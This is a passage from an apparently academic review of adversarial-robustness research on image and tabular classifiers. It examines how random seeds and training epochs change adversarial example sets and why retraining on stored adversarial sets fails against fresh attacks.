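The order matters because the first images shape the pattern v, and later images contribute only if v doesn't already fool the network on them. With 10,000 training images and a budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, the resulting patterns had fooling ratios between 77.8% and 93.7% on 50,000 new ImageNet photographs, depending on the network.

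Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then shuffled the images in five different ways and computed a pattern for GoogLeNet from each ordering. They compared each pair of patterns by their normalised inner product, which is 1 for patterns in the same direction and 0 for patterns at right angles. No pair had a product above 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of about 84°. All five patterns met the required fooling ratio and stayed within the budget.

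Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues nevertheless describe the patterns as visually similar. An inner product can miss this similarity because it compares the patterns pixel by pixel. A fine texture shifted sideways by a few pixels looks the same to a person, but its inner product with the original can be near zero. An inner product of 0.1 would also be much larger than expected by chance. Two random patterns the size of a GoogLeNet input, which has 150,528 values (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), typically have an inner product of about 0.003, positive or negative.

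*Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) describes a universal perturbation against SAM2, a model that outlines objects in images and video. The seed determined which images were used for training and testing, and the attack's performance also varied little across five seeds on each of three datasets.

A new seed matters more to a defender here than with PGD, where it only gives another sample from the same distribution. Two universal sets contain the same kind of photographs shifted by two different fixed patterns, so a classifier could probably learn to tell them apart almost perfectly. A defender who trains on 50,000 images with one pattern has seen only one draw from the distribution of patterns. Training a new generator from another seed is similar, because every image in the resulting set depends on a single random training run.

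### The attacked model's seed

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, measured the effect of changing only the model's seed. They trained two copies of an ImageNet network, Inception v3, with different initial weights and orders of the training data. They then attacked each copy using 1,000 test images and a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other copy.

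They used FGSM, its repeated version I-FGSM, and an iterative attack that moves the image towards the class the network gives the lowest probability. The transfer rate is the share of examples fooling the attacked copy that the other copy also got wrong. The other two columns count all 1,000 altered images. Each range covers both directions between the copies.

| Attack | Error of attacked copy | Error of other copy | Transfer rate |
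|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65–66% | 52% | 56–58% |
| I-FGSM | 78–79% | 50–51% | 41–46% |
| Least likely class, iterative | 99–100% | 32–35% | 13–15% |

The strongest attack on the original copy transferred worst. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of one network. The least-likely-class attack probably affected the second copy even less than the table indicates, because the transfer rate includes images that the second copy already misclassified, and this kind of network gets about 22% of unaltered images wrong.

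Changing more than the seed made little further difference. FGSM examples from the two copies transferred at 58–59% to a network with a different activation function (the function each unit applies to its input) and at 47–51% to the newer Inception v4. Most of the loss in transfer therefore appeared when only the seed differed.

Some adversarial examples depend on the seed much more than others. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked one CIFAR-10 network with PGD and ran the resulting images through four copies trained from other seeds. They measured how far each adversarial change moved the copies' average output, and divided this by the typical distance between the outputs for ordinary images of the two classes involved. A score near 0 means that the output hardly moved, so the attack had exploited a quirk of one network. If the score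 is near 1, the change moved the output about as far as switching to an ordinary image of the other class would.

At small budgets, a sizeable share of the successful examples exploited quirks of the attacked network. At larger budgets, most used features that the copies shared. Adversarially trained networks resisted attacks on quirks well, but their protection failed once the budget was large enough to change the shared features, which for CIFAR-10 was about 32 on the 0–255 scale.

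Crawford and colleagues also made examples designed not to fool other copies. After the small random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training were applied, the attacked network gave the original label to 85.7% of these examples, but it still gave the attacker's label to 95.1% of ordinary PGD examples. Small changes to the image therefore usually undo an attack that is specific to one seed, even against the network it was made for.

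Networks can begin to share attack directions very early in training. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) trained pairs of networks to tell cats from dogs, using different initial weights and data orders, and after each training step measured the angle between the two networks' adversarial perturbations, averaged over 100 test images. In one pair, the angle fell from nearly 90° to below 40° after a single step, when both networks were still at chance accuracy (50%).

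BenShmuel traces the alignment to the first layer of weights. The first updates to these weights pointed in similar directions in both networks, even though the networks were trained on different images. A likely reason is that each update is a weighted sum of the training images, which have much in common. If the update is large compared with the random initial weights, the two networks soon respond to similar patterns. The effect was stronger with Adam, a training algorithm whose first steps are relatively large, than with plain gradient descent.

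The learning rate also had a lasting effect. Pairs trained at two different rates reached about the same accuracy, but the angles between their attack directions were very different. How much a model's seed matters therefore depends partly on how the model was trained.

However, a small angle between two networks' perturbations in these experiments does not guarantee transfer. BenShmuel subtracted every angle above 90° from 180°, so perturbations pointing in nearly opposite directions count as closely aligned. In that case, a perturbation that fools the first network might make the second more confident in the correct answer.

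Partial transfer also appears outside image classification. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that examples made on a model trained with a different seed still fooled the target, though less often than a direct attack did.

How easy an image is to attack seems to depend more on the image than on the model's seed. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) compares the lengths of adversarial perturbations across MNIST networks trained from five seeds. The lengths varied less between seeds for a single image than between images for a single seed.

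*Certified robustness* is the share of inputs for which a proof rules out any successful perturbation within the budget. It can be much less stable across seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten model seeds, with a gap of 83% between the best and the worst. Attack success may vary less, because a proof can fail on an input that no attack would break.

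### Why different perturbations can work equally well

Two perturbations at nearly right angles to each other can fool the same network, and a perturbation can fool a second network whose own attack direction is very different. A simplified case shows how both can happen. Suppose the classifier's answer changes once an image has moved far enough in one direction, u. Take two perturbations of equal length, each with 32% of its length along u and the rest in unrelated directions. Both change the answer if they are long enough, even though their normalised inner product is only 0.32², or about 0.1, which means they are about 84° apart.

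In an image with 150,528 values, a random perturbation typically has about 0.26% of its length along u. Each of the two perturbations therefore moves the image about 120 times as far along u as random noise of the same length would. They can be equally effective while having little in common besides this movement along u. Real networks have many class boundaries, so two perturbations may also succeed by pushing an image towards different wrong classes, without sharing any useful direction.

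The same arithmetic applies to two models whose attack directions are 84° apart, if both models are roughly linear near the image. A perturbation along the first model's direction has a tenth of the effect on the second model that an equally long perturbation along the second model's own direction would have. It therefore fools the second model if it is at least ten times as long as a direct attack would need to be.

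This fits what Kurakin and colleagues found when they doubled the budget from 8 to 16. The number of examples that fooled the attacked copy rose by less than 1%, because nearly all examples had already fooled it at 8, but the number that transferred rose by more than 20%.

A stable attack success rate across seeds is weak evidence that the adversarial sets resemble each other, and it doesn't show whether training on one seed's set will protect against another's.

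### The missing experiment

The direct test would be to train a defence on the adversarial set from one attack seed and test it on sets from many other seeds, all computed against the same original model. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a network on ten universal perturbations, but they tested it with a new perturbation computed against the fine-tuned network, so both the seed and the target model changed.

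The effect of the seed would probably depend on the attack. A defence that has learned one large PGD set should do about as well on a set generated with another seed. With universal perturbations, the number of patterns in the training set would probably matter more than the number of images.

The closest existing study is *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Akhtar, Liu and Mian, 2017). Akhtar and colleagues left the target network unchanged and placed a second network in front of it, trained to undo the perturbation. The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues was too slow to produce more than about a hundred perturbations, so Akhtar's team made more by adding up random positive multiples of the ones they had. With a detector that decided when to use the corrected image, the defence reached a success rate of up to 97.5% on new images that might carry unseen perturbations.

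This suggests that a defence can generalise from a varied pool of universal perturbations to new ones. It doesn't show how well training on a single pattern would work, or how many seeds are enough. The protection seems limited to similar attacks. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) reports that the same defence did very poorly on universal perturbations from a different algorithm, and that several simple input transformations worked better.

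## What does the stage of training change?

Unlike a new seed, further training shifts an adversarial set in a particular direction. The network being trained may be either the attacked model or a generator that produces the attacks. In online adversarial training, the attacked model changes while the attack procedure stays the same. When a generator is trained, the attack changes and the attacked model can stay frozen. The attacked model's stage is harder to interpret than the generator's because adversarial training also changes the model's defence, so a model at epoch 100 has already learned from 100 epochs of attacks.

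### Neighbouring epochs of one model

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how well adversarial examples carry over from one epoch to the next. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they adversarially trained a target model and saved copies of it from the three preceding epochs. They also trained three models that differed from the target only in their random seed. They made adversarial examples on each of these six models and tested those examples on the target.

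Zheng and colleagues measured transfer with two ratios. One compares how many examples fool the target with how many fool the model they were made on, and the other compares the loss on those two models. (The printed definitions have the target in the denominator, but they treat higher values as better transfer, so the numerator and denominator were probably swapped.) Both ratios were above 0.93 for all three earlier epochs, and higher than for the models from other seeds.

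So one to three more epochs of training on very similar attacks changed the target's weak points less than a new seed did, and the older examples still worked almost as well as before. However, a high ratio doesn't mean that a new attack on the target would produce similar images, since very different perturbations can fool the same network.

### Reusing old perturbations

Zheng and colleagues used this overlap to reduce the computation that adversarial training needs. Ordinary online training discards each adversarial example after one update, but their method, ATTA, stores it. In the next epoch, the attack starts from the stored version and takes one or a few steps against the current model, staying within the perturbation budget around the original image. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch for ten epochs raised the loss as much as 12 steps from a new start. On MNIST, one step per epoch for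 40 epochs matched 35 steps from a new start.

Random cropping and flipping of the training images complicates this, because a perturbation made for one crop doesn't line up with the next. ATTA therefore reverses the crop or flip before storing the perturbation. Without this step, the robust accuracy of the one-step version on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.96% to 42.55%.

Zheng and colleagues write that a model's parameters change drastically early in training, which tends to make perturbations from early epochs useless later. On CIFAR-10, they therefore discarded all stored perturbations every ten epochs and started again. They never did this on MNIST, where the one-step version still reached 96.31% robust accuracy. They don't report results with and without these resets, so it is unclear how quickly old perturbations become less useful.

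The table gives their CIFAR-10 results against 20-step PGD.

| Training attack | Robust accuracy | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step, new start each epoch | 22.3% | 435 |
| 10 steps, new start each epoch | 47.07% | 2,027 |
| 1 step, stored start (ATTA) | 50.96% | 134 |
| 10 steps, stored start (ATTA) | 54.33% | 690 |

Reusing perturbations accounts for only part of the time saved. With ten steps in both cases, ATTA still took only a third as long, probably because Zheng and colleagues trained it for only 40 epochs. The shorter training may also have helped its accuracy, because adversarially trained networks often get worse when trained for too long.

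### Robust overfitting

After a certain point in adversarial training, the error under attack keeps falling on the training images but rises on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the test error under attack was lowest, at 43.2%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. By the end of training, it had risen to 51.4%. Over the same period of training, from the lowest error to the end, it rose from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100, and from 62.7% to 85.5% on ImageNet with an attack budget of 4 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

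Ordinary training rarely has this problem, and practitioners often train for as long as they can. Rice and colleagues found that keeping the best earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, matched nearly all the gains reported for newer training methods over PGD training. Their best checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 56.8%, above ATTA's 54.33%, although the networks and test attacks differed.

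*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is slight at a perturbation budget of 2 and more severe at larger budgets such as 8.

A separate failure, catastrophic overfitting, affects training with a one-step attack and is much more sudden. In an example from *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. The model still resisted the FGSM attack used in training, so the training records looked normal. Neighbouring epochs can therefore differ more than they did in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

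### Old examples on a much later model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network and attacked its epoch-60 checkpoint using training images. They then tested the examples that fooled it, 78.38% of the total, on later checkpoints of the same network, from epoch 150 onwards.

The result depended on the learning rate. When it stayed constant, the later checkpoints classified fewer than 25% of the old examples correctly, even after at least 90 more epochs of adversarial training. When Wang and colleagues divided it by 10 at epochs 100 and 150, the later checkpoints classified most of the old examples correctly, but this improvement did not carry over to test images.

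The number of epochs between two checkpoints is therefore a poor measure of how much the model has changed. Ding and colleagues treat training time as a distance in their prediction about more distant epochs, although that prediction is about a changing generator rather than a changing model.

The attack used a budget of 16, twice what the network had trained with, so many of these examples might have fooled any similar network. Testing them on a network trained from another seed would have shown how many depended on this particular network.

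### Training a new model on each checkpoint's images

The experiments so far test whether old adversarial examples still work. Tian and Mao instead examined the induced distribution at each stage, and asked how hard it is for a new model to learn. Their procedure, which they call an induced distribution experiment, has four steps:

1. Run online adversarial training and save the model at a series of checkpoints.
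2. Attack each checkpoint with PGD, using all the training images and all the test images. This gives each checkpoint its own perturbed training set and perturbed test set.
3. For each checkpoint, train a new model from random initial weights on the perturbed training set, with no further attacks, until it makes no training errors.
4. Test that model on the perturbed test set from the same checkpoint.

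The experiments were repeated five times with different seeds. The table gives average test errors for the new models. The reduced ImageNet has ten broad classes, such as dogs and trucks.

| Dataset | Earlier checkpoint | Test error | Later checkpoint | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 | 3.6% | 120 | 23.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 | 19% | 120 | 48.99% |
| Reduced ImageNet | 20 | 21.65% | 60 | 38.52% |

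On all three datasets, the error rose at about the time robust overfitting began. On MNIST there was no robust overfitting, and the error stayed low throughout. Tian and Mao also varied weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, in the CIFAR-10 adversarial training. More weight decay reduced both the robust overfitting and the new models' test error, and less increased both.

The 3.6% error at checkpoint 80 is surprisingly low, since Tian and Mao put the error of ordinary training on unaltered CIFAR-10 images at about 4%. The attack may have made the images easier to classify. PGD uses the correct label to choose the direction of the perturbation, on test images as well as training images, so a model that has learned the pattern can infer the label from the perturbation. In the earlier logistic regression example, the pixel changes alone are enough to identify the class. The error may have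 risen later partly because the perturbations no longer revealed the label as clearly.

Each new model was trained and tested on images from only one checkpoint, so these figures don't measure transfer between checkpoints. The 23.89% error at checkpoint 120 means that a model trained on that checkpoint's images misclassified 23.89% of new images from the same checkpoint. Testing every new model on every checkpoint's test set would show how well a model trained on checkpoint 80's images, for example, classifies checkpoint 120's. These transfer errors could be high even between two checkpoints whose own distributions are both easy to learn, if their perturbations follow different patterns.

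Tian and Mao also treat the perturbed training and test sets as independent samples from one distribution, which is a problem because the checkpoint had trained on the training images but not on the test images. Once it has memorised the training images, PGD may produce different kinds of perturbation for the two sets, so the new model would face a shift between training and testing. In that case, robust overfitting would cause the rise in test error, not the other way round. An experimenter could avoid this by training the checkpoints on half of the training images and the new models on the other half.

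### Local dispersion

Tian and Mao suggest that later distributions are harder to learn because the attack's results become more scattered. They measure this with local dispersion:

γₜ(x, y) = E ‖ Qₜ(x + ρ) − Qₜ(x + ρ′) ‖²

Here ρ and ρ′ are independent random perturbations within the budget, and Qₜ(x + ρ) is the image that PGD reaches against checkpoint t when it starts from x + ρ and stays within the budget around x. Local dispersion is therefore the average squared distance between two PGD results for the same image from different random starts. It measures the effect of the attack's seed. The experiments indicate that this effect depends on the stage of training, so a baseline for chance variation measured at one checkpoint may be wrong for another.

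If the dispersion is small, two slightly different versions of an image end up close together after the attack, so a model that has learned one should also do well on the other. Tian and Mao support this argument with a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's average loss on m training examples and its expected loss on new ones. With probability at least 1 − τ,

gap ≤ (2β/√m) · √E[γₜ] + 2β√d · ε/√m + (2B/√m) · ( √(ln(1/τ)/2) + 1 )

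In this formula, β is the most the loss can change per unit of distance between images, B is the largest possible loss, d is the number of values in an image, and ε is the budget. The guaranteed limit on the gap rises with dispersion and falls as the number of examples grows.

The case for dispersion rests on the measurements, because the theorem in the 2023 preprint gives weaker support than it appears to. The theorem holds for a classifier chosen before the training examples are drawn, whereas the new models in the experiments were fitted to those examples. For a classifier chosen in advance, a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, already limits the gap to B√(ln(2/τ)/2m), which doesn't depend on dispersion and is always smaller than the last term of Tian and Mao's bound. With 50,000 examples, B = 1 and τ = 0.05, Hoeffding's limit is 0.006, while that last term alone is 0.020.

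Those measurements fit the explanation. Dispersion rose during adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the reduced ImageNet, and fell on MNIST. Meanwhile, the adversarial examples moved closer to the original images but spread over a wider range of directions. Tian and Mao conjecture that the class boundaries become more intricate as the network memorises its training images, so nearby starting points lead PGD in different directions.

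A spread of directions alone does not make a distribution hard to learn. On MNIST, the perturbations' directions also spread out as training went on, but the perturbations shrank enough for dispersion to fall, and the new models' errors stayed low.

### Rival explanations of robust overfitting

*Adversarial Training May Induce Deteriorating Distributions* (Tian and Mao, 2025), the published version of this work, describes the link between harder distributions and robust overfitting as a correlation. Both could have a common cause, and the learning rate is an obvious candidate. If Tian and Mao numbered their checkpoints by epoch and followed the schedule of Rice and colleagues, the first learning rate cut came at epoch 100, between checkpoints 80 and 120.

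*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) attributes robust overfitting to adversarial examples on which the model already has low loss. Yu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 and left out examples whose loss fell within chosen ranges. Robust overfitting disappeared when they left out low-loss examples, but not when they left out high-loss ones. Most of the harm came from examples whose loss had become low only after the learning rate cut. They suggest that as the model becomes more robust, an attack of fixed strength becomes too weak on some images, and continuing to train on these makes the model worse.

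This is direct evidence about cause, because Yu and colleagues intervened in the training instead of only observing it. However, they removed low-loss examples from the start and high-loss examples only from about epoch 100, so the two tests differ in timing as well as in the size of the loss. Their finding also conflicts with an earlier account in which high-loss examples were the cause.

Wang and colleagues have an explanation that fits the finding about low-loss examples. Suppose an attack adds a faint cat-like pattern to a training image of a dog. With a large learning rate, the network cannot learn to label such images correctly. After the learning rate is cut, it can memorise them, and so learns to associate the cat-like pattern with dogs. An attacker can then make the network mistake a test image of a cat for a dog by strengthening a pattern that cats already have.

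If this is right, a model that mistakes more training images of dogs for cats before the learning rate is cut should mistake more test images of cats for dogs afterwards. Wang and colleagues found this correlation across pairs of classes. It strengthened after the cut and stayed close to zero in a run without one. The memorised training images would also have a low loss, as in the experiment by Yu and colleagues.

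Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, consider the existing explanations unsatisfactory and propose another. They argue that cutting the learning rate first improves robustness by reducing random variation in the parameters. But as training continues, the loss becomes more sensitive to small changes in the parameters, and this eventually outweighs the benefit. All of these explanations are compatible with the induced distribution becoming harder to learn, but none requires the distribution itself to be the cause.

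### Generators at different epochs

A generator can change during training even if the classifier it attacks stays fixed. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), Naseer and colleagues trained a generator on images of paintings against a frozen ImageNet network, Inception-v3. After each of several epochs, they used the generator to alter 1,000 ordinary photographs with a perturbation budget of 16 and tested the results on normally and adversarially trained versions of another network, Inception-ResNet-v2.

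As the generator's training went on, its images fooled the normally trained version more often and the adversarially trained version less often. Naseer and colleagues report similar behaviour with other networks. They therefore trained generators for ten epochs to attack normal networks, but stopped earlier for adversarially trained ones.

They explain the difference by what the generator learns from its target, a normally trained network. The generator gradually comes to produce the kind of perturbation that such networks are weak against, and adversarially trained networks have already been trained on perturbations of this kind. The images also look different, with smooth changes at the first epoch and strong, fine-grained patterns by the tenth.

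A separate test gives some support to this explanation. Slightly blurring the generator's output, which weakens fine patterns, raised the fooling ratio on the adversarially trained version from 64.8% to 75.9% but lowered it on the normally trained version from 99.8% to 97.6%.

Whether a later generator is stronger therefore depends on which classifier it attacks. The adversarially trained network in Naseer and colleagues' experiment had never trained on images from their generator, yet the generator fooled it more often at some epochs than at others. The variation in AdvFoolGen's fooling ratio after retraining could have arisen in the same way, and testing the same images on an undefended classifier would not rule this out.

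## Why does retraining on a stored set fail?

A new seed or a later epoch changes an adversarial set even without a defence. When an attacker recomputes the attack against a retrained classifier, the new set also depends on what the classifier learned in retraining. A linear classifier with two weights is enough to show how this dependence can defeat the defence, and even leave the classifier worse off than having no defence.

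Suppose each example has two features and a label y, which is +1 or −1. The average example is (0.8, 0.1) for class +1 and (−0.8, −0.1) for class −1. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the total. The margin is that total multiplied by y, so it is positive when the prediction is right. An attacker can move each feature by at most 0.5. Suppose also that each weight can only be −1, 0 or 1, and that training picks the weights that give the average example the largest margin.

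Training on the original data gives the weights (1, 1), with a margin of 0.9. The attack lowers both features by 0.5 in class +1 and raises both by 0.5 in class −1. The average example of class +1 becomes (0.3, −0.4) and its margin falls to −0.1, so the classifier misclassifies it. The defender stores the attacked examples and retrains on them. The table shows the margins for three possible sets of weights.

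| Weights | Original examples | Stored adversarial set | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (1, −1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

Retraining gives the weights (1, −1). In the stored set, the second feature averages −0.4 in class +1 and +0.4 in class −1, so a negative weight is the right choice for those examples. But a fresh attack on the new weights raises the second feature in class +1 instead of lowering it. The average class +1 example becomes (0.3, 0.6) and the margin is −0.3, worse than the undefended classifier's −0.1. The weights (1, 0) don't use the second feature and would have kept a margin of at least 0.3 under any attack within the budget.

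Adding the original examples to the training set doesn't help. On an equal mix of original and stored examples, (1, −1) has an average margin of 0.7, compared with 0.55 for (1, 0).

### The penalty in each objective

The same calculation works for any linear classifier. The most damaging perturbation is −yε · sign(w), where w is the list of weights, so it is identical for every example in a class. If w₀ is the original list of weights and w is the new one, then for an original example x

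margin on the stored set = y(w·x) − ε · w·sign(w₀)

margin under a fresh attack = y(w·x) − ε · Σ|wᵢ|

Each line subtracts a penalty from the ordinary margin. In the first line, a weight that keeps its old sign adds to the penalty, and a weight that changes sign reduces it. Training can therefore cancel the penalty, or even make it negative, by reversing the signs of some weights. In the second line, every weight adds its absolute value to the penalty, so training can reduce the penalty only by making the weights smaller.

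If none of the original weights was zero, the two margins differ by 2ε times the total size of the weights that changed sign. In the example, one weight of size 1 changed sign, so the margin falls by 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, from 0.7 to −0.3.

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the second penalty for logistic regression, although their printed formula gives it the wrong sign for class −1. It resembles L1 weight decay, a standard penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, but it is subtracted from the margin inside the loss, so it stops mattering once the classifier is confident enough.

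### Repeating the retraining

The defender could attack the retrained classifier, store the new examples and retrain again. In the example, the class +1 points in the new set average (0.3, 0.6), so training picks (1, 1), the original weights. Another round gives (1, −1) again, and the weights keep alternating between the two forever.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove a general version of this for linear classifiers. They assume that each feature has opposite averages in the two classes, and that the features are independent once the label is known. A feature is "non-robust" if the attacker's budget is at least the absolute value of the feature's average, which lets the attacker cancel or reverse that average. In each full round of attacking and retraining, a nonzero weight on such a feature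 either changes sign or becomes zero. With enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier never converges.

The cycle disappears if the training objective contains the formula for the attack, so that the penalty changes along with the weights. Balcan and colleagues prove that the best classifier then gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero. They tested both methods on artificial data with one strong feature, which matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak ones. Repeated retraining gave 100% accuracy on the original examples but 0% robust accuracy, while training with the formula gave 70% on both measures.

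Their analysis also identifies a stored set that would have worked. Suppose the attack in the two-weight example had lowered the second feature by 0.1 instead of 0.5. That feature would average zero in both classes, so it wouldn't help the retrained model tell them apart. The original stored set failed because the attack moved the second feature too far. But choosing the right distance requires knowing the average of every feature, which is easy with two features and much harder with the internal features of a neural network.

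Practical adversarial training takes one or more gradient steps after each attack, so it falls between full retraining and the exact formula. Balcan and colleagues varied the number of steps for a linear classifier that distinguishes MNIST zeros from ones, with a budget of 64 on the 0–255 scale. With one step per attack, robust accuracy was about the same as with the exact formula. It was about 10 points lower with two steps and almost 20 points lower with three. With five steps, robust accuracy after ten rounds was around 20%, compared with 80% for the formula.

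Training on a stored set can therefore become harmful within a few updates, at least when all images in a class share one perturbation. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples for neural networks were still effective at fooling the model after three more epochs of training, but training on such examples might not protect the model against new ones.

### Fine-tuning on universal perturbations

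Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2016. They computed ten universal perturbations against VGG-F, an ImageNet network, and trained the network for five more epochs. Each training image had a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten perturbations, chosen at random. They scaled the perturbation for each image to the smallest size that fooled the network, because always adding it at full size led to more overfitting.

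They then computed a new universal perturbation against the fine-tuned network, with a budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, and its fooling ratio was 76.2%, compared with 93.7% before fine-tuning. For a second round, they computed ten perturbations against the fine-tuned network and trained it for another five epochs. The fooling ratio of a new perturbation was then 80.0%, and no further round brought it below 76.2%. The network's error on unaltered images also rose slightly.

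Unlike in the linear example, retraining gave some protection. The lack of progress after the first round may mean that further retraining removed old weaknesses but created new ones. Testing the first ten perturbations on the network after its second round could have shown this, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Stored and online training on census records

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) compared stored and online training directly. The paper is mainly about how adversarial training affects men and women differently, and it includes the stored set as an example of what not to do. They used Adult Income, which contains 45,222 census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attack could change six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours, but not categories such as occupation. A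 budget of 0.2 allows each field to move by up to 0.2 standard deviations.

They tested logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. For the stored set, they used PGD against an undefended model to make ten adversarial copies of the data, then trained a new model on these copies and the original records. They then ran a fresh PGD attack on each finished model. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%.

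| Model and training | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, undefended | 76.45 | 73.08 | 68.82 | 64.12 |
| Logistic regression, stored set | 69.56 | 54.98 | 40.38 | 29.58 |
| Logistic regression, online | 74.02 | 73.28 | 72.54 | 71.88 |
| Neural network, undefended | 78.27 | 73.77 | 68.58 | 62.75 |
| Neural network, stored set | 78.61 | 34.12 | 13.17 | 4.45 |
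| Neural network, online | 77.53 | 76.61 | 75.55 | 74.20 |

Under attack, both models trained on stored sets did far worse than the undefended models. At a budget of 0.3, the attack changed 93.61% of the correct answers from the neural network trained on a stored set into wrong ones, compared with 18.64% for the undefended network and 3.30% for the one trained online. An ordinary test would not have revealed this weakness, because the network trained on a stored set had the highest accuracy of any model on unaltered records.

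The linear example suggests that retraining on a stored set probably fails because the model can learn to predict the label from the stored perturbations. A new attack can then add perturbations that the model associates with the wrong label. Rivas and Frank don't test this explanation.

The stored-set results have less support than the others. Rivas and Frank report the undefended and online results as averages over three seeds with standard deviations. For the stored sets they kept only overall averages, so readers can't compare the methods seed by seed or see how much the results varied. They also left out these models' fairness figures, which failed a consistency check between files. Even so, the 32-point gap for logistic regression at a budget of 0.2 is very large compared with the other two versions' standard deviations, which were below half a point.

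The online attack also could not use its full nominal budget of 0.3. It took ten steps of 0.01 from the original record, so it could move a field by at most 0.1. The models trained with it were still robust to a test attack that could use the full 0.3. That test attack used only one random start, so a more thorough search might have lowered some of the scores.

### A learner that sees each example once

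*Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (Cairns, Brito da Silva et al., 2026) makes a similar comparison with Fuzzy ARTMAP, a learner that processes each training example as it arrives and then discards it. It sorts inputs into thousands of small categories, each with a label, and gives a new input the label of the best-fitting category. If that label is wrong during training, Fuzzy ARTMAP looks for a better category or creates one.

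In the offline version, Cairns and colleagues first trained the learner on the original images. They then attacked this fixed model and trained the learner further on the resulting examples. In the online version, they attacked the current model after each image and trained on the result immediately.

They call adversarial examples made for an earlier version of a model "stale", because the model's class boundaries have since moved. They hold that the final model should be tested with attacks computed against that model, however the training examples were made. Choosing the single best category gives an attack no useful gradient, so they used a smooth approximation of that choice to guide PGD.

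The table compares these fresh attacks with examples transferred from a small convolutional network. It gives robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over budgets from 0.05 to 0.35 on a 0–1 scale. USPS contains handwritten digits from American mail, and EMNIST-Letters contains handwritten letters.

| Dataset | Attack | Undefended | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | Fresh | 20.03 | 11.64 | 24.06 |
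| USPS | Transferred | 44.62 | 58.95 | 53.23 |
| MNIST | Fresh | 58.36 | 13.99 | 48.18 |
| MNIST | Transferred | 87.03 | 84.29 | 83.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fresh | 19.69 | 12.25 | 28.15 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Transferred | 65.60 | 67.49 | 66.16 |
| EMNIST-Letters | Fresh | 29.97 | 10.58 | 21.63 |
| EMNIST-Letters | Transferred | 74.89 | 65.53 | 63.92 |

Offline training was the best of these three options on USPS and Fashion-MNIST under transferred attacks, but the worst on all four datasets under fresh attacks. The gap was largest on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, where the offline model's robust accuracy was 76.64% against transferred examples and zero against fresh ones.

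Online training did better than offline training under fresh attacks, but on MNIST and EMNIST-Letters it still left the learner less robust than one with no defence. Cairns and colleagues conclude that recomputing the attack isn't enough on its own in this setting. One possible reason is that the learner never returns to earlier examples, so attacks computed early in the pass, against a model that has seen very little data, are never updated for the later model.

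Another of their results suggests that staleness only partly explains the offline collapse. In a selective version of offline training, they used only the adversarial examples that caused a wrong answer. These examples still came from attacks on the same kind of fixed model, but robust accuracy under fresh attacks on MNIST was 50.65%, compared with 13.99% when they used every example. On all four datasets, the selective offline version did slightly better than the selective online version. For this learner, which examples it trained on seems to have mattered at least as much as whether they were up to date.

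### The attacker's response or chance?

In all three experiments, the researchers computed the final attack against the retrained model, so the attack could adapt to the defence. But the final attack was also a new run, so chance differences between runs could in principle explain some of the failure.

PGD's random start is unlikely to explain the logistic regression results on census records. A formula gives the most damaging perturbation of a linear model, so the starting point makes almost no difference. On the undefended model, one-step FGSM and ten-step PGD with a random start gave the same balanced accuracy to two decimal places at every perturbation budget. Running PGD on that model again would therefore have produced nearly the same adversarial examples, so the retrained model's low scores must come mainly from recomputing the attack against it.

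Thakur and colleagues' DeepFool experiment supports the same conclusion for neural networks, because their retrained classifier resisted most of the old examples but almost none of the recomputed ones.

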